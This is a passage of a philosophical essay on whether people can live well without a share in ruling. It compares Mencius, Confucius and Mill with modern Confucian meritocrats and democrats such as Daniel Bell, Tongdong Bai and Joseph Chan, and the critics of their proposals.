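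Grammatically, the sequence lists what people who want to order a state must do first, without telling everyone to want this. One can also read it as a path that everyone should follow to the end, in which case a person who stops at the household has an unfinished life. But the text says that everybody, from the emperor to the common people, should treat self-cultivation as the root, and it makes no such demand about governing. Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century philosopher who did most to make the treatise canonical, thought that every child should have an elementary education but reserved the "greater" learning for the sons of the nobility and the most talented commoners. On his view, the last steps were for a minority, and most people could follow the first ones fully.

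Later Confucians summed up the complete ideal as "inner sage, outer king", a person of perfect character who also brings order to the world. The phrase first appears in the *Zhuangzi*, a largely Daoist classic, and neither Confucius nor Mencius uses it in the texts we have, though it fits their heroes well enough. How its two halves relate bears on whether a good life requires ruling. Kingship may simply be what sagehood looks like when a sage has power, or a sage who never benefits the people through government may be incomplete. Mencius's remark that failure does not diminish the junzi favours the first view, and the anxiety he attributes to Confucius gives some support to the second.

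The outer half of the ideal also involves personal sacrifice. In 3A4 Mencius praises Yu, who drained the great flood and later became king. Yu worked away from home for eight years and passed his own gate three times without going in. He would have had little opportunity for the first joy of the junzi, so in this respect his service to others made his own life poorer.

### Farmers, rulers and the capacity for sagehood

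Mencius 3A4 is also the passage that comes closest to a theory of why some people govern and others do not. Mencius is arguing with a follower of Xu Xing, who preached a return to simple farming and held that a worthy ruler should farm beside his people and cook his own meals. On this view, a ruler with granaries and treasure lives off his subjects. Mencius asks whether Xu Xing weaves his own cap and makes his own pots and iron ploughshare. He trades grain for them, because making them would interfere with his farming. Mencius replies that ruling is at least as demanding as pottery, so a ruler cannot do it properly and farm as well. "Some labor with their minds, some labor with their strength," he says, and those who use their minds bring order to the others, who feed them in return.

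For centuries the educated elite cited this passage from Mencius to justify its own position. The argument shows only that governing is a specialised job and that those who do it may live on taxes. It doesn't show who should choose them or whether the choosers may dismiss them. A modern democracy also pays full-time legislators and officials, and Mill, who wanted skilled people to do nearly all the work of government, could have accepted most of what Mencius says.

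Mencius's remarks about the people who labour with their strength matter more for the question of the good life. If they have enough to eat and wear but no teaching, he says, they sit in idleness and are "little different from birds and beasts". This is close to Mill's picture of a flock of sheep nibbling the grass, but Mencius has a different remedy. The sage-king Yao appoints a minister to teach the people the proper relationships between father and son, ruler and minister, husband and wife, old and young, and friends. The farmers become fully human by learning to treat one another properly, without helping to decide anything about the state, and only one of the five relationships concerns government.

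Mencius also denies that farmers and kings differ in moral capacity. In 6B2 Cao Jiao, a ruler's brother, asks whether everyone can become a Yao or a Shun, the two most admired sage-kings. Mencius says yes. He explains that a man who says he can't lift a duckling, or can't walk respectfully behind his elder brother, is merely not trying. Mencius thinks a man can follow Yao and Shun just by treating his parents and elder brothers as he should. When Cao Jiao asks to stay and study with him, Mencius tells him to go home, where he will find plenty of teachers.

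If this is right, ruling was not part of the sage-kings' excellence, and a person could match them without leaving the village. Shun himself came from the fields and was already remarkable before anyone gave him power. The flourishing claim then holds even for the highest life. But 6B2 also weakens the case for leaving government permanently to one group of people. If everyone could become a Shun, the difference between those who labour with their minds and those who labour with their strength must come from education and effort, and a government could influence both. Meritocrats can reply that, as one contributor to the online discussion *Confucius: Democracy Advocate?* puts it, the early Confucians may have thought that everyone has what it takes to become a junzi, but they did not imagine a society in which everyone would be one.

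The classics differ most from Mill on how the people improve. In *Analects* 12.19 Confucius compares the virtue of the junzi to wind and that of the common people to grass, which bends when the wind blows over it. Eno notes that "junzi" here may mean a moral exemplar or just a man in power. Either way, people become good largely by responding to somebody better. In *Mencius* 7A13 the subjects of a true king move towards the good every day and "are unaware who leads them there". Mill would have called these people passive and doubted that anyone can acquire a virtue without noticing.

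Other passages limit the contrast. In Analects 12.1, Confucius says that being humane "proceeds from oneself" and asks how it could come from others. Like Mill, he thinks nobody can be good on another person's behalf. But he thinks people get the practice they need by mourning their parents, receiving guests and keeping their word, whereas Mill thinks this practice leaves out concern for the public.

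Subjects in the Confucian classics do not always owe their rulers gratitude. According to *Confucian Meritocracy and Passive Virtues* (Kim 2025), modern meritocrats think moral education should teach deference, dependence and childlike gratitude towards good rulers. Mencius is hard to cite in support of teaching gratitude, because the subjects of his true king "give no thanks" for what they receive.

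### What the people may do about a ruler

Mencius thought that a ruler could forfeit his position. In 1B8 (*Liang Hui Wang II* on the Chinese Text Project, in James Legge's Victorian translation), King Xuan of Qi asks about Tang, who banished the last king of the Xia dynasty, and King Wu of Zhou, who overthrew the last king of the Shang. The king asks whether a minister may put his sovereign to death. Mencius answers that a man who outrages benevolence and righteousness is "a mere fellow", and that in the Shang case he has heard of the killing of a fellow, but not of the killing of a sovereign.

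This was bold to say to a king, but it was close to official history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mencius explains that the founders of the Zhou had justified their own rule by claiming a mandate from Heaven. Mencius makes the title of king depend on conduct, which implies that a tyrant's subjects owe him nothing as king. But he does not say that those subjects may remove him, and Tang and Wu were powerful lords with armies. In 7A31, a pupil asks whether a worthy minister may banish an unworthy ruler. Mencius answers that it is usurpation unless the minister has the integrity of Yi Yin, a legendary minister who banished his king and later brought him back.

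Mencius gives the people's opinion more weight in choosing officials. In 1B7 he advises King Xuan not to promote a man just because his attendants, or even all his senior officers, recommend him. When all the people call the man worthy, the king should look into the case and employ him if he finds they are right. He should dismiss officials by the same procedure. The people influence the decision but the king makes it, much as modern Confucian meritocrats promise that wise leaders will consult widely. Confucius was warier of majorities. Asked in *Analects* 13.24 about a man whom his whole village loves, he says that this is not good enough, and that it is better if the good villagers love him and the bad ones hate him.

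The most democratic-sounding passages are 7B14 and 5A5 of the *Mencius*. In the first, Mencius says that the people matter most, the altars of the state come next and the ruler comes last, and that whoever wins the support of the mass of the people becomes king. In the second, he says that Yao could not give the world to Shun but could only propose him to Heaven, whose acceptance showed in what people did. After Yao died, the lords and those with lawsuits went to Shun instead of to Yao's son, and singers sang of Shun. Without this popular approval, Shun would not have been the rightful king. But the people had no agreed way of giving their approval, and no later chance to withdraw it short of the dynasty's collapse.

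### Order, merit or popular approval

Modern scholars draw three incompatible political lessons from these texts. The political theorist Loubna El Amine, in *Classical Confucian Political Thought* (2015), argues that for the early Confucians the main purpose of government was to produce political order, not to make people virtuous. Jin (2021), in *Confucian Justification of Leadership Democracy*, places El Amine among those who read the texts as treating the people's welfare as a means to a stable hierarchy and giving commoners no political agency.

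Much in the classics fits El Amine's reading. Eno too thinks that Mencius adopted most of his theoretical positions in order to restore the peace and unity of the early Zhou. When Confucius tells Duke Jing of Qi to let rulers be rulers and sons be sons, the duke agrees at once, since otherwise he might have grain and be unable to eat it. Confucius also praises Guan Zhong, a minister who kept peace among the warring lords, despite thinking little of his manners and extravagance. But both Confucius and Mencius say explicitly that order and prosperity are not enough. Confucius would first enrich the people of Wei and then teach them (*Analects* 13.9), and in the *Mencius*, Yao worries about his subjects' morals after he has fed them. Defenders of El Amine's reading can reply that moral teaching serves order too, since people who are good to their parents and elders seldom start rebellions (*Analects*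 1.2).

El Amine's reading would weaken the classical case for the flourishing claim more than the case for democracy. If the early Confucians were mostly thinking about order when they assigned farmers to the fields, they were not judging that farmers could live fully good lives there. The three joys would still be evidence about the junzi, but the division of labour in 3A4 would not be evidence about what farmers need.

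Confucian meritocrats agree with El Amine that the classics give commoners no real say, but they treat the people's welfare as what makes a government legitimate. Bai, for instance, has called one of his proposals "a Mencian version of limited democracy". Jin objects that this account of legitimacy leaves out popular approval, since a government might make people prosperous and still lack their support. He developed the criticism in an article, *Classic Confucian Thought and Political Meritocracy: A Text-based Critique*.

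Jin accepts that the texts are elitist. He reconciles this with popular approval by separating the ethical standards that the Confucian elite should impose on themselves from the political rules that apply to everybody. The elite may demand sagehood of themselves, but they must respect the limited political agency of common people and let them choose who governs before trying to improve them morally. He concludes that Confucian values justify free and fair elections for the top leaders, combined with government by an elite. He calls this "leadership democracy", a term he borrows from Max Weber.

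Jin has good grounds for saying that Mencius cares about approval as well as welfare. But to get from approval to elections, Jin also needs the premise that voting is now the best way to find out whom the people accept, and the classics cannot supply it. A meritocrat could suggest surveys or a referendum on the whole system instead. The argument does not depend on voting being good for the voters, because leaders could need the people's approval to rule rightly even if a person can live just as well without ever voting.

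Stephen Angle, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, is more interested in who should take part. In the online discussion of Confucius and democracy, he says, "Was Confucius a democrat? Nope." But he separates what the early Confucians believed from what later Confucians, in different circumstances, can or should believe. For later Confucians, he favors participation. Angle's list of publications (2026) includes a 2009 article on *The Necessity of Participation* and a forthcoming restatement, *The Inclusive Scope of Confucian Participation*. One can reach an inclusive reading by starting from the idea that everyone can grow morally and concluding that the active public role the classics expected of gentlemen should be open to all.

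The texts only partly support this reading. Confucius says in *Analects* 8.9 that a ruler can get ordinary people to go along with him but cannot get them to see why, which counts against it. In its favour, Mencius says in 7A15 that every toddler loves his parents, and that all anyone need do is extend this love "throughout the world". A person who is good only to his relatives has not done this. He needs some way to act on behalf of strangers, and the gentlemen Mencius taught usually did so by holding office. Mencius never had to consider whether a farmer or a shopkeeper also needs a share in power for this, or can do it well enough through neighbours, schools and charities.

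## Daniel Bell and Tongdong Bai on leaving national government to the able

Daniel Bell and Tongdong Bai would both deny ordinary people an equal say in national government. Bell first argued that people in Confucian societies have cared more about their families than about their states, and later that a country as large as China needs leaders with long experience of governing. Bai argues from Mencius that people with full-time jobs cannot judge national policy well. Both would let ordinary people be far more active than Mill's good despot would, but only Bai would let them vote for a national legislature.

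### Greek gymnasiums and Confucian families

Bell's fullest discussion of citizenship, which is mostly about sport, is the fifth chapter of *Beyond liberal democracy* (2006), "What's wrong with active citizenship?" Active citizenship here is the ideal of a citizen who takes a constant personal part in the affairs of his city. The chapter grew out of *Citizenship and State-Sponsored Physical Education* (2004), an article Bell wrote with Wooyeal Paik. It begins with the puzzle of why the small states of ancient Greece paid for far more physical education than those of China before its unification, although the states in each place fought one another constantly and needed fit soldiers.

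Every important Greek city had at least one publicly funded gymnasium. Aristotle complained that the Spartans trained their children too hard. His evidence was that only two or three athletes had won at Olympia both as boys and as men, so even he assumed that a city should want Olympic victories. Chinese rulers drilled their soldiers but did little else to promote physical training. Individual prowess even fell into disrepute as mass infantry replaced aristocrats in chariots, because armies now depended on coordination.

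Paik and Bell explain the difference partly by citizenship. Greek citizens shared in governing their state, which Aristotle thought should ideally be small enough for them to know one another's characters. Slaves did much of the hard labour, which gave citizens time for politics and the gymnasium. The Chinese states were larger and had monarchs, and their people remembered the Zhou dynasty as a golden age when one ruler governed all the states.

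They also had different loyalties. In *Analects* 13.18, which Paik and Bell cite, Confucius thinks a son should cover up for a father who has stolen a sheep. Educated men were not closely tied to their own states, and Mencius travelled from state to state looking for a ruler who would adopt his ideas. Care for one's family and hope for the whole world left little room for devotion to the state. In the review *Bell Daniel A., Beyond Liberal Democracy*, Billioud (2006) says Bell concludes that active citizenship is unimaginable in Confucian societies, because their tradition values the family more than the polis (the Greek city-state) and takes an elitist view of politics.

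The comparison works better as history than as an argument about the good life. Even as history it needs some caution, because Paik and Bell admit that the Chinese records are limited and come mostly from the elite. If their explanation is right, people in Confucian societies have not felt the lack of active citizenship, but they might still have lived better with it. Mill also thought Athenian public life was exceptional, and he concluded that other peoples were worse off without it. Bell's point about leisure is more of a problem for Mill, since the Athenians Mill admired had slaves to do their work. But voting, jury service and a term on a parish council take much less time than Athenian citizenship did.

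Billioud also objects that Bell's focus on a few "central" values hides the conflicts within each society, and that Bell pays little attention to twentieth-century Confucians, who disagreed about democracy. "Unimaginable" is too strong, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have a Confucian heritage and now elect their national leaders.

### Democracy at the bottom, meritocracy at the top

In 2006 Bell proposed pairing an elected national house with an upper house of scholars chosen by competitive examination. According to a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the elected house would check flagrant abuses of power and the scholars would resist pressure for short-term benefits. By the time he published *The China Model* (2015), Bell had abandoned this proposal because he thought voting gives people such a sense of power that the elected house would overshadow the scholars' house.

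Bell replaced the two houses with three levels of government, which he describes in *Introduction to The China Model* (2018) as "democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy at the top". Villagers elect their local leaders. Governments in between try out policies, and the central government spreads the ones that work. The ruling party chooses the country's top leaders, promoting people who have done well lower down. Bell thinks this requires a single ruling party, because officials will not accept decades of training if an election can give the top posts to somebody else.

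Bell's case against electing top leaders consists of four complaints about democracy. Ignorant or selfish majorities adopt bad policies and oppress minorities. Rich minorities buy influence. Voters neglect people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations. Competition for votes worsens social conflict. Bell pairs each complaint with an institution that might do better, such as Singapore's president, who can veto policies that would harm future generations.

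By Mill's two tests of a government, the first three complaints concern the management of public affairs. Only the complaint about conflict bears on how citizens live, since Confucians count good relationships as part of a good life. In *Assessing China's Political System*, a reply to six critics, Bell (2017) writes that competitive elections would probably "further poison social relations in China". He has since stressed that harmony leaves room for dispute, saying in an article by HKU (2026) about his latest book that people who trust one another can disagree "without poisoning the whole social relation". If so, it isn't obvious why they could not also vote against one another.

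Bell wants leaders with intellectual ability, social skill and virtue, and proposes a different way to find each. Examinations modelled on the imperial ones would test intellect. Social skill is hard to examine, so he suggests looking at traits that go with it, such as age and sex, and he wants more women in high office. In *Choosing Confucianism*, an interview with Frenkiel (2012), he suggested reserving perhaps half of the highest posts for women. For virtue he relies mainly on review by colleagues, who know how a person behaves at work.

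He also told Frenkiel how the Communist Party's Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers, chose its own secretary general. Colleagues, including retired officials, nominated candidates. More than ten people sat a written examination, and the department put the papers in a corridor where anyone could read them. Five candidates went on to an oral examination by ministers, vice-ministers and professors. Inspectors then looked into the work and character of the best three and recommended two. Twelve ministers voted, and the winner needed at least eight votes.

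Bell heard about this apparently rigorous procedure from the minister in charge, and it covers a single post inside the department. He thought that publicising such procedures would make people trust the system more. By 2017 he had changed his mind about how much publicity was possible. On a visit to Shanxi province he asked a local leader of the department why its decisions could not be more open. The official asked how universities choose professors, and Bell admitted that the committees deliberate in private. The official added that the department selects its own staff partly for their ability to keep secrets. Bell concluded that some secrecy is an unavoidable drawback of choosing the best candidates.

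Jean-Marc Coicaud, one of the six critics, cited a study that found that merit counts at the lower levels of the party while loyalty and hierarchy matter more near the top. Bell answers that high officials need allies to get things done, so the greater role of loyalty and patronage there may show that the system is working well. This makes his claim that China selects its leaders on merit very hard to test, since he can count both strict examinations and personal connections in its favour. A reviewer in ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model* complains that the book "is not an account of the real China". Bell replies to this kind of criticism that he was describing an ideal most Chinese share, to show how far the government falls short of it.

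### Corruption, entrenched elites and consent

Bell accepts that leaders chosen for their ability may abuse their power or become a closed caste, and that everyone else may not see why they should obey. Against corruption he proposes independent supervisory bodies, higher salaries and better moral education. He once suggested giving leaders six months' leave to read great books, especially the Confucian classics. He also argues that a government that claims to be made up of virtuous people has a special reason to punish corruption, because each scandal damages the whole system and not only the officials involved. He thinks this may help explain the party's long campaign against corruption, though he worries that the campaign relies too much on fear.

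To keep the elite open, Bell would recruit party members from many social groups, allow ideas of merit to change, and encourage leaders to speak humbly. He would also narrow the economic gap between leaders and the people they govern. The philosopher Huang Yushun, Bell's colleague at Shandong University, presses the difficulty in the same journal issue as Bell's summary. He draws on Michael Young, the British sociologist who made the word "meritocracy" famous in a 1958 satire. Young later wrote that the old aristocrats had some reason for restraint because they knew they owed their position to birth, while people who rise through education believe they deserve to be on top.

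Young's point matters for the good life because people can suffer from being told that they are inferior, however well their rulers treat them. In *The China Model*, Bell welcomes how imperial China gave failed examination candidates a respected place in local life, and he wants more recognition for people outside the political system. Such recognition could help a good deal, but a government that justifies its power by its superior ability and virtue will find it hard to convince people that it does not look down on them.

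Bell thinks only more political participation, including some form of explicit consent, can solve the problem of legitimacy. The party can appeal to national pride or to its record, but pride can turn into resentment of foreigners, and the strength of its record depends on the latest economic figures. In the 1980s and 1990s, Bell says, most people agreed that the government should reduce poverty through growth. That agreement has weakened now that growth has brought pollution and a wide gap between rich and poor, so he thinks the people need a larger part in setting the government's priorities.

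Bell therefore proposes a referendum on the whole system. In *The China Model*, a yes vote would approve rule by selected leaders for a fixed period, perhaps fifty years (in 2017 he mentioned thirty), together with more freedom of speech and association. He had hoped that people would think harder about such a basic question than they do in ordinary elections, as he had seen them do in Quebec's two referendums on independence. Britain's vote to leave the European Union changed his mind. He now suggests that voters might first have to pass a multiple-choice test on the political alternatives, set by independent experts.

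### How much Bell leaves to citizens

Under Bell's proposals, citizens vote for village leaders, speak more freely than they can in China now, form social organisations, and take part in public consultation and deliberation. They cannot vote for the country's top leaders or form political organisations that openly challenge the party's rule. They also vote on the system as a whole in a referendum, but someone who turned eighteen just after one might be sixty-eight before the next.

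Bell has also become less confident about local elections. In *The China Model* he judged that they were generally improving, but he later saw that vote-buying was common in Shandong. He now wants some selection on merit at the local level too, and would accept some democracy higher up. Under this arrangement, citizens could influence many decisions but would seldom control one. An able person can still hope for office by joining the party and working up through it.

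In 2017 Jia Peitao, another of the six critics, argued that having the vote may itself be a necessary part of living well for people who are responsible for themselves. Bell replied that he could not argue against such a different starting point, except by pointing to surveys in which most Chinese people care more about how well a government performs than about how it came to power. He added that the ideal of social harmony has much deeper roots in China than the ideal of individual autonomy.

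This shows that few people in China may miss the vote, but not whether they would live better with it. Bell's reply also does not address Mill, who did not rest his case on autonomy. People could become duller and more selfish, as Mill feared, without complaining about it in a survey.

Bell limits his argument to countries like China, which weakens it as a defence of the claim that people can flourish without a share in ruling. He says he would not abolish national elections in Italy or Canada, where people support them. He thinks elections may suit small countries, because their mistakes do less harm to the rest of the world. But if people need a share in power to live well, they need it in China as much as in Denmark. Bell could accept this and say that the dangers of bad government in a country of China's size are more important. He would then be admitting that citizens lose something.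 To hold that they lose nothing, he needs an argument about human beings in general.

Like Mill, Bell expects education to create pressure for change. As people become more educated and move to cities, he writes, they "will also have different sorts of needs", so China has good reasons to become more open and pluralistic. But he thinks that freer speech, more consultation and a referendum will satisfy this pressure.

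### Bai's division of labour

Bai, who reviewed *The China Model* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks Bell gives the present Chinese government too much credit. He prefers to work out a political model from the Confucian texts, mostly the *Mencius*, so that it does not depend on how well any one government performs. He offers his proposals as improvements on liberal democracy anywhere, not only in China.

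In *Against Political Equality*, Bai starts from the Mencian idea that everyone has the same moral potential. But people develop it to very different degrees, and Bai thinks those who have achieved more should have more political power. He accepts much of what egalitarians want, including upward mobility and rulers who are accountable. However, he thinks complete equality is unattainable and says we should instead seek a kind of inequality "that benefits the worst-off the most".

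Bai's argument about work builds on Mencius's reply to Xu Xing's follower. Mencius used the division of labour to excuse rulers from ploughing, and Bai uses it to limit the power of people who do other work. He argues that a person with a full-time job has little time or energy to study national affairs, so his judgement tends to follow his immediate interests or the last demagogue he heard. In *Democracy or Hierarchy?*, Patten summarises Bai as holding that voters choose leaders for their likeability, ignore foreigners and future generations, and readily override minorities. According to Sungmoon Kim, writing in the same symposium, Bai thinks ordinary people can tell whether they are satisfied with their government but cannot work out which policies have satisfied them or would do so in future.

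Lack of time is a better reason for limiting people's power than lack of intelligence, and it applies to a surgeon as much as to a bricklayer. It also explains why Bai treats local government differently, since somebody who works all day can still know whether the school roof leaks and whether the mayor is honest. An obvious reply is that a government could give people more time. It could shorten the working week, make election day a holiday, or pay a randomly chosen group of citizens to study a question for a month. Bai doubts that such measures can go far enough, and discusses their limits in part of his third chapter.

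Bai proposes electoral democracy at the local level and considerable autonomy for the regions. At the national level, an elected lower house would share power with a meritocratic upper house, whose members would be chosen by examination, recommendation or experience. The rule of law and most liberal rights would remain. Under this system, citizens would have full control only over local affairs, but they would have some control over national policy, which Bell would deny them.

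This is close to the two-house scheme that Bell abandoned, and the two men disagree about whether it would last. Bell thinks the elected house would gradually take over, and notes that no East Asian democracy adopted a Confucian upper house. Bai replies that Bell's own system depends on a referendum every fifty years or so, in which the people could also reject it. He asks why education could teach them to support one-party government but not an upper house. He thinks East Asian countries copied Western democracy because nothing else seemed to be succeeding at the time. He also denies that a meritocracy needs one-party rule, because able politicians out of power can find other useful work, as they do in the United States.

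### Equally good lives or good enough ones

The strongest part of Mill's case is that people without public duties stop caring about strangers. Bai answers that compassion can hold together modern societies, which consist largely of strangers. On his reading of the early Confucians, everyone has some compassion, which first grows within the family and can then extend to neighbours, fellow citizens and finally the whole world, though it stays stronger towards those who are closest. If this is right, people learn to care about others through family life as well as by serving on a jury or parish council.

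Bai admits that care for one's family and care for the public often conflict, but he thinks they are continuous and that a person can usually learn to harmonize them. Mill would say that a feeling needs to be acted on, and that kindness at home does not prepare anyone to weigh the claims of people he will never meet. Bai's citizens can act on their care for the public, since they run their own towns and vote for a national house. Bai can therefore accept more of Mill's argument than Bell can, and still hold that people do not need an equal share in power.

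It is harder to say whether Bai thinks the governed live as well as those who govern them. His standard of benefit to the worst-off requires only that the least fortunate do better under his constitution than under its rivals, which they could do while living less well than their leaders.

Bai's other premises suggest that the lives would be unequal. He wants to give power to people who are morally as well as intellectually superior, and for Confucians moral self-cultivation is a large part of a good life. If his upper house chose its members well, they would on average live better lives than the people who could not qualify. But this would be because of the characters they had before taking office. A village teacher of equal virtue who never sat in the upper house would live just as well, as Mencius's three joys imply. So Bai can hold the flourishing claim and still think that many of the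 governed live less good lives than their rulers.

If the governed achieve less because their jobs leave them no time to develop political judgement, society is arranged so that most people cannot acquire a valuable ability. Bai could reply that political judgement is a specialised skill, like surgery, and that nobody's life is worse for lacking it. This is plausible for detailed knowledge of tax law, but less so for the ability to think fairly about what strangers need. Bai wants everyone to have that ability, yet he expects it to be rare enough to justify an upper house.

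### Objections to government by the selected

Patten argues that Bai's idea of government as a service can mean two things. Government could serve all of people's legitimate interests, which might include an interest in how it makes decisions, or only their interests outside politics, such as health and income. If Bai means only interests outside politics, he has assumed that people have no stake in the decision-making process itself, which democrats deny. If he means all legitimate interests, he has to show that good results outweigh whatever interest people have in taking part.

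Bai's mixed system could be defended on the broader reading because it gives everyone some part in the process. A defender would have to say that a partial share satisfies most of the interest in taking part. Patten also asks which results count as good. Bai mentions economic growth, but people need a political system partly to decide how much growth is worth compared with other goals.

Patten also objects that Bai compares democracies as they are with a meritocracy as it ought to be. Real upper houses would attract corruption, and whoever chose their members would have enormous power and tend to reward loyalty. Members who had done well in life might also struggle to see the point of view of people who had not. The United States, Bai's main example of democratic failure, is a poor one because the Senate, the Electoral College and the Supreme Court all limit what a majority can do. Voters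 may not be narrow by nature. An economy that rewards people all day for pursuing private gain may make them so, and it would have the same effect on those who pass the examinations.

Patten also doubts that Bai's combination of liberal rights and limited democracy would be stable, because people would use their freedom to demand equal votes, and the government would have to give in or take the freedom away. Mill made the same prediction about a despot who allows a free press. This prediction is less convincing for Bai's system, where citizens already elect one house and so have less to demand. Britain kept a largely hereditary upper house with real powers for a long time after most men could vote. But it cut those powers back in 1911, which is some evidence for Bell's view that elected houses eventually prevail.

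Zhang Qianfan, a constitutional scholar at Peking University, agrees with Bell that Confucian philosophers have spent long enough on concepts and ideal constitutions and should ask whether their readings of the classics could work in real politics. But Bell thinks electoral democracy has basic defects that Confucian meritocracy can help cure, while Zhang thinks China should have elections.

Bell's argument from feasibility is weaker than it may seem. He has argued that China's one-party system is not about to collapse, so reformers should try to improve it. Yet in 2017 he admitted that he had rushed to publish *The China Model* because he feared the system would collapse first. His own reforms may also be infeasible. Luigi Caranti objected that a fair referendum would have to offer democracy at all levels as the alternative, and that the party would never allow such a question. Even if elections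 are impossible in China for now, people there might still live better with them.

Franz Mang's *Political Meritocracy and Its Betrayal* is more concerned with what rulers do with the idea of merit. It begins with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and positive liberty, the freedom to achieve one's goals and master oneself. Positive liberty is an attractive ideal, but Berlin saw that a ruler can replace what people want with what they ought to want, and then force it on them in the name of their own freedom. Mang's example is Pol Pot, who spoke of liberating the Cambodian people. About 1.5 million of them died under his rule.

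Mang thinks that political meritocracy invites a similar betrayal, in which rulers say that government by the best people will benefit everyone, then silence or even kill those who stand in the way. He asks who has benefited from China's success, and points to the Uyghurs whom the government has sent to camps for "re-education" and the more than 1.4 million people displaced by the Three Gorges Dam. He acknowledges that Bell wants China to be less repressive and to respect the rule of law, but objects that Bell's model gives the victims no power to insist on these changes.

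The comparison with Pol Pot proves little by itself. He did not choose officials by examination, and tyrants can abuse the word "democracy" too, as he did when he called his state Democratic Kampuchea. The Uyghurs are a better example, though a difficult one for both sides. In 2006 Bell argued that less democratic governments in East Asia had protected minorities better than democratic ones, and China's camps for Uyghurs are strong evidence against his argument. But Uyghurs make up less than one per cent of China's population, and a majority of voters might not have protected them either. The reviewer of Bell's 2006 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews would rely on independent courts to protect minorities, and Bai's constitution could include such courts.

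Berlin's worry also applies to an idea in the classics. He found it horrifying that some people could manipulate others so thoroughly that the others "do their will without knowing what they are doing". The subjects of Mencius's true king also improve without knowing who leads them. Mencius had good example in mind, not manipulation, but subjects who do not know what is influencing them cannot tell the two apart.

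Mang's argument gives people a reason to want a share in power even if they can develop good characters without one. A good life requires some security against one's own government. If citizens are secure only when they can remove their rulers, they need a share in power as protection. Bai can point to courts, legal rights and an elected house that could refuse to pass oppressive laws. Bell's citizens would depend mostly on supervisory bodies inside a system that one party controls, and could reject that system only through the referendum.

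## Joseph Chan on why taking part in common life is enough

Joseph Chan thinks people can live well without a share in ruling, but this does not lead him to distrust democracy. He defends national elections, whereas Bell and Bai would both keep at least part of national government out of voters' hands. Chan thinks that people grow morally by carrying real responsibilities in a shared undertaking, which need not be political, and that a country should hold elections for other reasons.

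Chan taught at the University of Hong Kong from 1990 to 2021 and now works at Academia Sinica in Taiwan. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he was the founding director of the university's Centre for Civil Society and Governance and co-wrote a book on policymaking in Hong Kong, described in the subtitle as a "semi-democracy". He therefore had first-hand experience of a place with active associations but only limited popular control over the government.

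### Tasks and responsibilities outside politics

Chan stated his view most directly in a 2014 exchange with Stephen Angle, who argues that people cannot grow fully in virtue without taking part in politics. In the passage that Ziliotti quotes, Chan replies that moral growth depends on sharing "a common life" and having real duties within some group or institution. He doubts that the group has to be political.

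Chan claims only that those who think politics is necessary have not made their case. He doesn't say that politics teaches people nothing, or that anyone has shown that families and associations teach enough. But if he is right, Mill's argument fails at the premise that work and family life give most people too little to use their faculties on.

Chan could borrow Mill's account of what jurors learn by weighing other people's interests. A nurse on a hospital's complaints panel, the treasurer of a temple and a shop steward settling a quarrel between two union members all have to do the same, and none of them needs a vote to do it.

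Whether such work can replace a share in government depends on what people are given to do. A man who packs boxes to someone else's instructions has a task in an institution, and perhaps a responsibility, but little to decide. Mill's clerk who only copied documents was in the same position. So Chan's argument works only if most people can take part in a common life in which they use judgement. In many associations a few members do nearly all the work, but jury service reaches people who would never volunteer for a committee. This matters because Mill was worried about a whole people, not only its most active members.

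Concern for strangers is harder to learn this way. Unions and clan associations look after their own members, while a juror has to be fair to someone he has never met and may dislike. Some associations, such as lifeboat crews and famine charities, do serve strangers. Chan's argument is strongest for a country where groups like these are common and open to anyone.

The groups also have to be safe from the government. If officials close associations that criticize them, as the Ming court did with some academies, members will learn mainly to be careful. People who have no control over their rulers may depend on those rulers' goodwill for the settings in which they are supposed to grow. Independent courts could reduce this danger without giving anyone a vote, but Chan's argument still requires a government to do more than leave people alone to raise their families.

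Chan writes about moral growth, but Mill thought that exclusion from politics also weakens intellect and initiative. This omission does not hurt Chan's argument much, since the peasants Mill himself describes developed both qualities by running their farms.

Some Confucian democrats find Chan's point hard to dismiss. Ziliotti reports that Sungmoon Kim wants his fellow democrats to face the possibility that people grow best through non-political associations, while a small elite makes the important political decisions. Kim responds by defending democracy for its ability to settle conflicts among people who disagree, and Ziliotti concedes that most people's moral growth may not need democracy. Their agreement shows that a Confucian can give up the argument from moral growth without giving up democracy. It doesn't prove Chan right, because none of the three has measured moral growth with and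 without a share in power.

### Authority as a service

In political philosophy, a perfectionist judges institutions by how well they help people live good lives. Chan's perfectionist theory of authority in *Confucian Perfectionism* starts from the mandate that the Zhou founders claimed to have from Heaven. Some scholars read the mandate as giving the ruler ownership of the land and its people, while others read it as giving the people ownership of their territory and a basic right to rule it. Chan rejects both readings because they treat authority as property. On his reading, Heaven gave the ruler only a right to make and carry out laws within a territory, and he kept that right only if he could protect the people and promote their well-being.

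Chan finds the same thought in Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, who wrote that "Heaven did not create the people for the sake of the lord". Xunzi added that the ancient kings did not set up ranks and salaries just to honour the men who received them. Chan concludes that rulers have power over the people, but that the people matter more than the office, which has value only for what it does for them. An officeholder still has worth of his own, perhaps a great deal if he is able and good.

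This service conception of authority is less demanding than the word "merit" suggests. Chan thinks a ruler needs enough virtue and ability, and loses the right to rule only by seriously harming the people. He does not think a country should replace a competent ruler whenever someone better comes along, because constant changes of leadership cause confusion. By this standard, an unremarkable elected government can be legitimate.

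The service conception is also why Chan denies that anyone, including voters, has a natural right to rule. He compares political rights to the powers of the police, which exist to protect the public. At a 2017 round table in Hong Kong, which Angle edited as *The Future of Confucian Political Philosophy*, he described this as treating political rights "as responsibilities rather than entitlements". He suggested that belief in a moral right to vote may make citizens complacent and give them an inflated sense of what they are owed. He gave no evidence for this, and many people who believe they have a right to vote also think of voting as a duty.

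Chan needs the common-life argument to keep his theory as open as he wants. Because he denies that moral growth requires taking part in politics, he can judge each political arrangement solely by how well it serves people and whether they accept it.

### Why acceptance matters

Chan thinks authority requires good service and also a bond between rulers and ruled, and that the people's willing acceptance is part of that bond. Chiu (2017), in *Democracy without Autonomy*, quotes his view that authority ultimately resides in "the 'hearts of the people'", and that force or official position alone cannot secure it. A ruler who fed and protected his subjects but whom they obeyed only out of fear would lack the acceptance that authority requires. Chan adds that the early Confucians saw the relationship between a trusted ruler and willing subjects as "ethically valuable and satisfying in itself".

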